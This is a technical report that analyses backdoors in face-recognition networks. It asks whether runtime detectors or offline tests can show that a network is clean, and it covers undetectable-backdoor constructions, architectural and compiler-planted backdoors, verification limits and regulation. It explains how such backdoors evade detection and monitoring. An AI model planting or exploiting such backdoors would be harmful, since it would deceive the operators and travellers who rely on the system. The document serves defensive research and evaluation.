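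An attack at enrolment can succeed even if every network is clean. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) introduces the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), which, despite its name, uses an adversarial example and plants nothing in a network. In the version that Le Roux and colleagues tested, an insider enrols while wearing a calculated pattern, and anyone who later wears the same pattern can match the insider. In the system in the table, FIBA had a survival rate of 23.6%, slightly higher than the 19.8% for the patch with a backdoored embedding network. Offline tests for backdoors can't detect this attack, so the operator has to prevent it by checking what people are wearing when they enrol.

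## Why a silent runtime detector does not show that a network is clean

A border gate could use a runtime detector for a year without reviewers tracing any of its alarms to a backdoor, and the network could still contain one. Unnervik, who developed a runtime detector himself, writes in his thesis that such a method will "never certify a network as being free of any backdoor", because it can only report a backdoor that has activated.

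The conclusion follows from three premises:

1. A runtime detector returns verdicts only on the images that people present to the system.
2. Whether a network has a backdoor depends on how it responds to every possible image, including those that nobody has presented yet.
3. The attacker decides whether and when to present the trigger.

A network has a backdoor if at least one image it could receive activates planted behaviour. A runtime detector checks only the images the system has received so far, so its silence does not rule out a backdoor that some other image would activate. This is true even of a white-box detector such as NIC, because it examines only the activations that the received images produce.

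S is also tiny compared with X. A colour image of just 55 by 47 pixels has 7,755 brightness values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 18,000 digits. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but the rest still far outnumber the times people pass through any gate.

A small sample can be informative if nobody has interfered with it. An inspector who tests randomly chosen light bulbs from a box learns something about the rest. The third premise rules out this reasoning at the gate, because the attacker can keep the trigger out of S until the day of the attack.

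### Two networks with the same record

For example, a clean network f and a backdoored network g could give the same result for every image except one of Bruce Lee wearing the checkerboard. The table shows whom each network recognises and what a perfect runtime detector would do.

| Image | f recognises | g recognises | Verdict with f | Verdict with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | Atkinson | Atkinson | accept | accept |
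| Lee | Lee | Lee | accept | accept |
| Another traveller with the checkerboard | that traveller | that traveller | accept | accept |
| Lee with the checkerboard, not yet presented | Lee | Atkinson | accept | flag |

The first three rows are the gate's record so far, and they are identical for f and g. Any rule that classifies f as clean from this record must also classify g as clean. A better detector does not help, because the verdicts in those rows are already correct.

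Real networks can come close to exact agreement, as the model-pairing experiments showed for ordinary faces, and an attacker can achieve it by changing the network's structure. Childress and colleagues describe a hidden branch that adds zero to the normal calculation until the trigger appears. They note that some more sophisticated versions slightly affect the output even without the trigger.

### How much a quiet year changes the probability

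Silence can still be weak evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how weak. The calculation needs some assumptions:

- At the start of the year, there is a 5% chance that the network has a backdoor.
- If it has one, there is a 10% chance that the attacker uses the trigger during the year, and then only once.
- The detector flags 67% of activations, roughly the rate for one combination of FaceNet and InsightFace in the model-pairing experiments.
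- Reviewers dismiss every false alarm and recognise every genuine one.

Among 20,000 gates under these conditions, each with its own network, 1,000 networks would have a backdoor. Attackers would use 100 of the backdoors during the year, and the detectors would catch 67. This would leave 933 backdoored networks and 19,000 clean ones without a confirmed alarm. The probability that a network without a confirmed alarm that year has a backdoor is therefore 933 / 19,933, or about 4.7%.

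In general, if b is the initial probability of a backdoor, u the chance that the attacker uses it and d the detection rate, then

P(backdoor | no confirmed alarm) = b(1 − ud) / (b(1 − ud) + 1 − b)

The table shows the result for b = 5% and several values of u and d.

| Chance that the attacker used the trigger | Detection rate | Probability of a backdoor after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 4.7% |
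| 10% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 0% | any | 5.0% |
| 100% | 67% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Even a perfect detector lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 5% to 4.5%, because attackers left 900 of the 1,000 backdoors unused. The operator cannot measure the chance of use, which matters more here than the quality of the detector. To reduce the probability to 1%, the product ud would have to be about 0.81. A detector that catches 67% of activations could not achieve this with one use of the trigger, even if the operator knew that the attacker had used it.

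The assumption about reviewers is generous. If they recognised only half of the genuine alarms, the probability would fall to 4.8% instead of 4.7%.

The 5% starting value is also a guess. With a starting value of 50%, a year without alarms would lower the probability to about 48%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when estimating the probability of events that have not yet occurred in the data. Starting values meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. For a face-recognition network, useful prior information includes who supplied it, who had access to the training data and how the network performed in offline tests.

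### What a million uneventful passages do show

A quiet period does put an upper limit on the rate of activations in the traffic that passed through the gate. If an event has probability p at each passage, the chance of seeing none in n independent passages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n passages without an event, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0 to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on analysing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

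At 10,000 travellers a day, a million passages take 100 days. If no alarm is confirmed in that time, the rate of detectable activations in this traffic is probably at most three per million passages. The detector catches only 67% of activations, so the limit for all activations is about 4.5 per million.

Even rates this low matter, because an attacker may need only one successful passage. A rate of three per million would mean an average of three detectable activations every 100 days at this gate. A longer quiet period lowers the limit, but the limit still allows an average of three activations in a period of the same length. After ten million passages, for example, it is three per ten million.

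The limit is also not an estimate of how many attacks to expect. An operator who treated three per million as the likely rate would prepare for about 11 attacks a year despite having seen none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire.

The rule of three assumes that the event has the same probability at every passage. That assumption may be reasonable for camera faults, but an attacker can wait for a particular day, so the rate in past traffic does not limit the future rate.

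The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age groups in drug trials. Suppose 1,000 of the million travellers wore a certain type of glasses. For them, the limit is three in 1,000, not three in a million. For a one-to-one backdoor, the relevant subgroup is the passages in which the impostor wore the trigger. If there were none, n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

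When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for them was, how many patients took part and for how long. The operator of a gate can look up the number of passages and the length of the period, but it is harder to establish how thorough the detector was, because its detection rate for an unknown trigger is also unknown. If both networks in a model pair have the same backdoor, that rate may be close to zero, and a million passages without an alarm would put no useful upper bound on the number of attacks.

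### Why an alarm is not proof either

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the gate raises roughly 100 false alarms a day, or about 36,500 a year. If each takes five minutes to review, that is more than eight hours of work a day.

Under the earlier assumptions, the expected number of genuine alarms per gate is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.67, or about 0.003 a year, so there would be about 11 million false alarms for every genuine one. Even at a gate where an attacker was certain to use a backdoor once during the year, the ratio would be about 54,000 to one. An unreviewed flag is therefore almost no evidence of a backdoor.

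Even if a review confirms that the network mistook one person for another, this does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Unnervik suggests that model pairing could also detect adversarial examples and natural backdoors, which can affect a network that nobody has tampered with.

Scanners that search model files for signs of tampering can also raise suspicion without proving that a backdoor works. Childress and colleagues report that one scanner, Guardian, examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings of various kinds. It labelled one public file, SoccerTwos.onnx, as containing an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues describe files like this as suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis had shown that the hidden branches could be activated. Elsewhere in the survey, however, they describe related findings by Guardian's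 developer as confirmed.

### What would confirm a backdoor

The checks described for model pairing can identify the traveller and a suspicious item. To confirm that the item activates a backdoor, the operator can then run a controlled test:

1. Photograph the traveller repeatedly with and without the item, under the same conditions, and record whom the network recognises.
2. Replace the item with other objects of the same size in the same place. If they have the same effect, the cause may be that they cover part of the face.
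3. Put the item on other people, to find out whether the effect depends on the traveller.
4. Run clean networks trained for the same task on the same photographs. If they make the same mistake, the weakness is probably not specific to the suspect network.

Suppose the network recognises Lee as Atkinson in 19 of 20 photographs with the item and in none of 20 without it. An ordinary recognition error is very unlikely to explain this. The case for a backdoor is stronger if other objects and other networks do not produce the same result.

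It would still not be conclusive, because someone could have computed an adversarial pattern that works only for this person and this network. This is less likely if the item is an ordinary object, such as a plain pair of glasses, than if it has an elaborate printed pattern.

The best evidence of tampering would come from the network's history. The operator might find, in the training data, photographs of the impostor with the item, labelled with the victim's name. Retraining the network without them should then remove the effect. If the attacker edited the weights directly, there may be no such photographs, but the altered weights might differ from an earlier copy the supplier kept.

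A network may still contain a backdoor no matter how long a runtime detector has run without raising an alert.

### Can the operator feed in test triggers?

The operator can show the network faces with various patterns and accessories instead of waiting for an attacker. This gets around the third premise for every trigger they try. Because they know who is in each image, they can also spot a wrong match without the detector.

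A large test of this kind is feasible. Pairing each of the 10,575 identities in CASIA-WebFace with each of the 50 accessories that Raj and colleagues collected gives 528,750 combinations. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per image, the network would process one image per combination in about an hour and a half.

Such a test can be more informative than a year without alarms. Suppose that, if the network has a backdoor, there is a 20% chance that the test includes a combination that activates it and that the operator notices the wrong match. A test with no suspicious results would then lower the probability of a backdoor from 5% to about 4.0%.

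Making that chance high is difficult because the impostor may be missing from the photo collection, and the trigger may be something the operator did not think of. Childress and colleagues discuss fuzzing, in which a tester feeds in many randomly altered inputs and looks for abrupt changes in the output. They note that an exhaustive search quickly takes too much computation, particularly if the trigger has several parts.

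DeBackdoor systematically searches through possible trigger shapes, patches and blended patterns, using only black-box access and very few clean images. It detected backdoors almost perfectly in its developers' experiments, but it depends on the trigger being one of the types it searches.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that a tester is very unlikely to find. In ImpNet, another attack in the survey, the compiler, which converts a network into executable code, adds the backdoor. The backdoor responds only to an extremely specific pattern of binary values, which a tester could not reconstruct without analysing the compiled code. The theoretical paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) formally defines backdoors that no efficient tester can detect by querying the network.

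An operator cannot tell whether the runtime detector works by trying test triggers on a network that may be clean. A working detector should stay silent if the network is clean, and also if the network has a backdoor but the operator has tried the wrong trigger. To check the detector, the operator needs a network with a known backdoor, such as those that Unnervik and colleagues trained for their experiments.

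Such a series of test triggers is an offline test, so any assurance it gives comes from the choice of test images. Some offline methods try to cover a whole set of triggers, which they must first define. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), for example, describes a verification method that starts from a constraint on the trigger, such as its size.

### Is long use evidence?

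Long use without a detection can be strong evidence against some backdoors. Suppose an all-to-one backdoor responds to a type of glasses that one traveller in 1,000 wears. About 3,650 people a year would accidentally activate it at the gate. Even a detector that missed a third of these activations would produce thousands of genuine flags, and reviewers would notice that the network kept matching different people to the same victim. A year without such flags would practically rule out this backdoor, provided the detector can recognise its effect.

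*Missing data as data* uses burglary reports to show that an absence of reported cases is stronger evidence when the reports cover more of the relevant population. Hearing from 99% of a city's residents that they had no burglary is much better evidence that there were none than hearing it from only 10%. A year's traffic through a face-recognition network includes many people with common glasses, but it may not include a single image of an impostor with a rare trigger.

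How much a longer quiet period lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on the attacker's plans. The earlier calculation used a 10% chance that the attacker would use the backdoor in one year. If that chance is the same every year and independent of the other years, ten quiet years lower the probability of a backdoor from 5% to about 2.6%.

Suppose instead that 10% of attackers use their backdoor every year, while 90% save it for an occasion that has not yet come. The gate's record would look the same as in the previous case, but the probability of a backdoor would level off at about 4.5%, however long the operator waits. Quiet years are evidence only against the attackers who use their backdoor every year.

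Updates also limit what the operator can learn from long use. If the supplier delivers a new version every six months, ten years without an alarm cover 20 different networks, each for only six months. The older records are still some evidence about the supplier, but an intruder could have planted a backdoor in only the latest version.

### Is protection more important than proof?

A runtime detector can be very useful to an operator who only wants to keep attackers from getting through the gate, whether or not the network is clean. In the example with 20,000 gates, attackers use 100 backdoors during the year. If the backdoors always work, all 100 attackers get through without a detector, but only 33 do with one. The risk of a successful attack at any one gate falls by two thirds, from 0.5% to about 0.17%. But a year without an alarm lowers the probability that a gate's network has a backdoor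 only from 5% to 4.7%.

This protection depends on an officer checking every traveller the detector flags. If an attacker could walk away and try again, three independent attempts would give a 70% chance of getting through at least once.

A runtime detector can also block an attack that offline tests did not cover. Model pairing needs no description of the trigger, so it could flag an impostor whose trigger was missing from every test, or a backdoor that someone added to the network after testing. Unnervik presents the method as a way to benefit from a network's normal behaviour while watching for a possible backdoor, and suggests that it could be a convenient way to deploy networks safely at low cost.

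If a detector deters attackers, its silence can be less informative. Suppose attackers learn about the detector and the chance that they use the trigger falls from 10% to 1%. The gate becomes safer, but a year without alarms then lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 5% to 4.97%, because an attack was less likely even if the network had a backdoor.

Whether the network itself is clean matters again if the operator wants to switch off the detector, use the network at a site without one, or pass it on to somebody else. A trial period without alarms is not a good reason to do any of these things, since an attacker who knows about the trial can wait until it is over.

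## Whether an offline test can show that a network is clean

A tester can examine the whole network offline before anyone uses it, so the test does not depend on when an attacker acts. But the tests described earlier return "clean" when a search or comparison finds nothing, and several of them missed backdoors that researchers had planted.

For "clean" to be a proof, the tester has to state exactly what the test rules out and then cover every case. A suitable statement might be:

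for every trigger τ in a set 𝒯 and every victim t, the network takes fewer than a share θ of the faces with τ for t

For example, 𝒯 could contain every patch of up to 10 by 10 pixels, and θ could be 50%. A tester who tries a million patches without finding a wrong match has checked the statement only for those million, but a proof has to cover every patch in 𝒯.

The statement describes how the network behaves, not whether somebody tampered with it. A network can fail the test because of a natural backdoor even if it was trained honestly, and the test can miss a planted backdoor whose trigger is not in 𝒯. The operator needs evidence about the training to show that nobody planted a backdoor.

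### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares an honest training algorithm with a malicious one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the network gives a different answer. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the malicious algorithm's networks from honest ones noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.

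Their black-box result uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a small circuit to the network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the network's answer. Otherwise the network works as before.

A tester who found an input on which the original and altered networks differ would have found a valid signature without the secret key. The proof therefore needs only the standard assumption behind digital signatures, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof applies to any classifier, including one for faces, but only against testers with black-box access. The construction is not designed to hide the circuit from someone who inspects the weights.

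The construction shows why runtime detection can be easier than offline detection. Finding a valid signature is practically impossible, but recognising one is easy because the network contains everything needed to check it. If the defender knew where the circuit was, a white-box monitor could raise an alarm whenever the circuit accepted a signature. An attacker at a border gate would have trouble using this backdoor, because a camera does not reproduce exact pixel values. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the signature less fragile.

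Their white-box result is stronger, because the tester may inspect every weight and all the training data. It covers a simple network with two possible answers, +1 and −1:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, with a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, if the weighted cosines are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, they sum to 1.1 and the network outputs +1. Adding the key changes them to about −0.9, 0.2 and −0.4, so the network outputs −1.

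A test that could tell the two distributions apart would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base encryption on them. A second construction, for a network with a different activation function, relies on another problem believed to be hard.

Neither white-box construction applies to a face-recognition network trained in the ordinary way. Both need a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes, but a face-recognition network has many layers, and training adjusts them all.

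### Extensions to deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closer to face recognition, because its backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same embedding. The first layer multiplies the input x by a random table of numbers A. The attacker chooses a secret vector z of ones and minus ones, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For example, if z is (1, 1, −1), one row of A could be (1.2, −0.7, 0.5), which gives 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0. Adding z to the input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, and the later layers cannot recover the difference.

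If A reduces n input values to m, the backdoored and honest networks differ statistically by order √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 values to 100 gives about 0.1. This limits how well any test can tell the networks apart, even with unlimited computing time. By contrast, finding a vector like z without the attacker's help is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

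The theorem has three conditions:

- the first layer is random, reduces the number of values and stays fixed during training
- the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

Face images meet the third condition, but ordinary training changes the first layer and does not enforce the second condition. The backdoor also differs from the ones in this report because it makes an altered image match its own original, which does not by itself let Bruce Lee pass as Rowan Atkinson.

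Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that backdoors in common deep image classifiers can be undetectable relative to a reference network with added random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, conjecture that backdoors in such classifiers can be undetectable. Neither group tested face recognition.

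An undetectable backdoor may give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in one of the white-box constructions from 2022, anyone can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the secret key provides. An operator might then be unable to tell the honest network from the backdoored one, but the two would be about equally easy to fool.

### Poisoned labels leave something to learn

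The white-box constructions above alter the random numbers or the weights directly. Most backdoors in face-recognition research instead come from poisoned training images, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it unlikely that such backdoors could be undetectable by their definition.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof assumes that information about the trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training plants the backdoor, the network has learned from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples, drawn in the same way, can run the same training and learn the rule too.

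Kaneko's result does not help much before deployment, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and an offline tester has none. It could help after an alarm, if the operator can take enough photographs of the impostor with and without a suspicious item. Kaneko tested the result on language models, not on faces, and stresses that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

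### No test works against every attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats an offline test as a statistical decision between two equally likely cases. Either all N training samples come from a clean distribution P₀, or a share γ of them comes from a poisoned distribution P_b. The tester receives the trained network and some extra clean samples, and must decide which case applies. A universal test must have an error probability of at most α for every permitted pair of distributions.

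The researchers allow only pairs that differ substantially. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample. It must be at least 1 − β, so β limits the overlap. They then prove that a universal test needs

N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) )

where |X| is the number of possible samples. With 10,000 possible samples, an overlap of β = 0.5 and an error of at most 5%, N must be at least 107. If the number of possible samples is infinite, no universal test does better than guessing.

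The proof covers a tester who has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. A tester with only the finished network has less information, so cannot do better.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean samples are drawn uniformly from |X| possibilities, while poisoned ones come from a secret half of them. A short list of poisoned samples looks like a short list of clean ones. The tester learns something only when samples start to repeat, which takes roughly √|X| of them, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

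For the 55 by 47 pixel colour images mentioned earlier, |X| has more than 18,000 digits. With β = 0.5, the required number of training images has more than 9,000 digits, while CASIA-WebFace has 494,414 images.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that some tests work on face networks. For any test, some pair of distributions defeats it, but that pair may have nothing to do with photographs of faces. A tester who assumes, say, that the trigger is a small patch has excluded most pairs, and the theorem no longer applies. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a working test has to include assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its developers state them. If those assumptions are wrong, a network that the test labels clean may still contain a backdoor.

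The result gives no clear reason to prefer runtime detection, which Pichler and colleagues analyse in the same framework. They also criticise published evaluations of both kinds of detection because almost all use only backdoored networks and do not report false alarms on clean ones.

### Recognising a trigger at the moment of use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study runtime detection because of the undetectability results for offline tests. They describe it as a game for networks that answer 0 or 1:

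1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original network f.
2. Chance selects one input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored network f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The attacker can alter the network in any way, and the defender can inspect all of it, but the trigger is chosen at random. Otherwise, the attacker could choose f and f* so that the two cases look the same.

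With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning is 1 − Θ(dε) or 1/2, whichever is larger. Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of networks is by the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defender learns the network's normal behaviour from a small sample of the network's answers, then predicts its answer for the input being checked. If the prediction differs from the actual answer, the input may be a trigger. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it is unlikely to include inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer. With d = 1,000, ε = one in a million and about 10,000 examples, a prediction is wrong at most 10% of the time, and the chance that the sample includes an altered answer is about 1%. The defender repeats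 this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

For a large network, the guarantee holds only if the trigger is extremely rare. If the VC dimension were ten million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in ten million. The strategy can also take far too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect every network of moderate size, though efficient defence is possible for simpler families such as small decision trees.

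Christiano and colleagues thus give runtime detection a guarantee that offline tests cannot have in the same generality. The guarantee does not cover the attacks on face recognition described so far, because the attacker in those cases chooses the checkerboard and the impostor, and the network returns an embedding instead of 0 or 1. Their strategy suggests a method similar to model pairing, in which the second network learns to imitate the suspect network on ordinary faces. The second network might not reproduce a backdoor that those faces never activate, but no experiment has tested this on face recognition.

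### Proving that no small trigger works

A tester who limits the set of triggers can sometimes prove that none of them works. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun do this for patches of 3 by 3 pixels on images of handwritten digits. A patch can appear in 676 positions and have 256⁹ brightness patterns, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ combinations. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 100 million years.

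They avoid this by calculating with ranges. If a neuron computes 2a − b and the pixels a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. The method carries such limits through the network and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a target digit, a position for the patch and a set of images.
2. For each image, calculate what the patch's pixels would have to satisfy to make the network answer with the target digit.
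3. Check whether one patch can satisfy the conditions for all the images at once.
4. Repeat for every position. If no position allows such a patch, the network is safe for these images and this target.

The ranges can be wider than the span of values the network can produce, so the method sometimes returns "unknown" for a safe network. When it returns "safe", no patch of that size works on all the images in the set.

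To extend the result to images outside the set, Pham and Sun add a statistical test. A trigger that works on at least 90% of images would work on all five images in a random sample at least 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at most 41% of such samples could be safe. If clearly more than 41% are safe, the tester can reject the hypothesis that such a trigger exists. In their example, 95 samples were enough for one target digit with the error probabilities set to 1%, so the verdict is strong statistical evidence but not proof.

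The first experiment checked 51 networks for each of the ten target digits, using up to 100 images per check. The method verified 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target digit. The table gives the average time per target digit for some of the larger networks.

| Network | Time |
|---|---|
| 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 6 minutes |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 49 minutes |
| 3 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 3 hours 57 minutes |
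| 2 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected layer | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The full statistical test takes longer, so it was run on only six small networks with at most 50 neurons per layer. In the best setting, it verified three of them for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. Other checks hit time limits of two or ten hours. In a clean network with three layers of ten neurons, the method found two patches that worked on at least 80% of images.

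Face networks are far larger. Even the compact MobileFaceNet produces about 200,000 values in its first layer alone, almost 200 times as many as the widest layer in the table. The running time in Pham and Sun's analysis grows with the cube of the layer width, so this difference would multiply it by about 7.5 million. The real increase would probably be smaller, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few pixels. The number of possible positions and victims would add further to the time.

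A one-to-one backdoor is also hard to rule out, because the tester would have to prove that no small patch makes the network identify photographs of Lee as Atkinson. Such a patch may exist even for a clean network, in which case no amount of computation would produce a proof. Pham and Sun note that changing a few pixels is often enough to attack a small set of images, and photographs of one person resemble each other.

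Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that some of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. One small change that fools a network on an image proves that the network is not robust there, and anyone can check that change quickly. A candidate trigger is harder to check because it must work on every image in a given range. Wurm proves that, when the trigger's pixels can take only certain fixed values, deciding whether such a trigger exists belongs to a harder class of problems than certifying robustness. A tool for certifying robustness therefore cannot decide whether a trigger exists with a moderate number of runs, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This result concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks may be easier.

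Some detectors offer a narrower guarantee. *CBD* (2023) describes a detector that is guaranteed to find a backdoor only if the trigger's size and robustness meet a stated condition. *RPP* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for finding poisoned training samples, but only if the trigger exceeds a minimum size.

A proof that holds for a network in theory may also fail for the network in operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to the computing environment, such as the hardware's numerical precision, rather than to the image. These particular backdoors have very large weights and are easy to spot, but a tester still needs to verify the network with the same hardware and settings as the live system.

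### Evidence about how the network was trained

A supplier could prove that it trained the network as agreed. Cryptographic methods allow one party to show another that it carried out a computation correctly, without the other having to repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this as a defence but warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers. Their white-box attack uses the agreed algorithm and data, and manipulates only the randomness. They suggest three remedies:

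- the customer supplies the random numbers
- the supplier proves that it drew them correctly
- several servers generate them together, at least one of which is honest.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It is also useful only to customers who have the data and the training algorithm and just need computing power. Many buyers of face-recognition networks also want the supplier's data and expertise.

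The proof would not show that the data are clean. If an attacker had poisoned a public dataset, the supplier could prove that it followed every step correctly and still deliver a backdoored network.

An operator with trusted data can train a new network from scratch. This removes a backdoor in the weights, but not one in the architecture. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. A backdoor built into the architecture still worked in 96.2% of cases, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the weights fell below 2%. The operator therefore also needs a trusted description of the architecture and trusted software to run it. Childress and colleagues also cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted sub-network.

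An operator who trains from scratch also loses much of the benefit of buying a trained network. The InsightFace network in the model-pairing experiments was trained on about 42 million images, and few operators have a trusted collection of that size.

A less demanding option is to train the delivered network a little further on clean data, but this is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives identical answers and stays unchanged under further training by gradient descent. The converted network is similar in size and needs only one extra layer.

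### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences change how the operator uses the network, so that a backdoor stops working even if nobody knows whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one that runs the network on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. Two images whose difference is much smaller than the noise then get nearly the same result, so a faint trigger has little effect.

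The operator has to know roughly how much the trigger can change the image. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a stronger trigger. A checkerboard or a pair of glasses changes many pixels a lot, and noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide much of the face too.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and three colleagues, takes a different approach, relying on a known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct rule is f(x) = 3x, but a backdoored program returns 99 for x = 5. To avoid asking about 5 directly, the operator chooses a random number, say 4, asks for f(5 + 4) and f(4), and subtracts to get 27 − 12 = 15, the correct answer. Both questions look random, so they are unlikely to activate the backdoor.

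According to Christiano and colleagues' summary of the results, such defences work efficiently for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another mathematically defined family, the defender can produce an entire clean network. No comparable formula connects a photograph's pixels to a person's identity. Adding two face images does not give a third face whose identity follows from the first two, so the method does not carry over to face recognition.

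### Official requirements and public evaluations

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to attacks on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The article does not require proof that a network is clean or prescribe a particular test.

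These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

The list includes remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that searches a crowd for wanted people. It leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a gate that only compares travellers with their passports may not be covered.

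The US standards institute NIST published an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It describes backdoor poisoning and lists countermeasures such as cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the finished network. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not define a test that a network must pass to count as clean.

NIST also runs the best-known public evaluations of face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST measures its error rates and speed on large collections of photographs. Separate evaluations cover presentation attacks and morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces. None of these evaluations appears to test for planted backdoors.

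A good result in such an evaluation gives little reassurance, because a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. A supplier could also submit a clean version for evaluation and deliver a different one, so a buyer would need to check that the two are identical.
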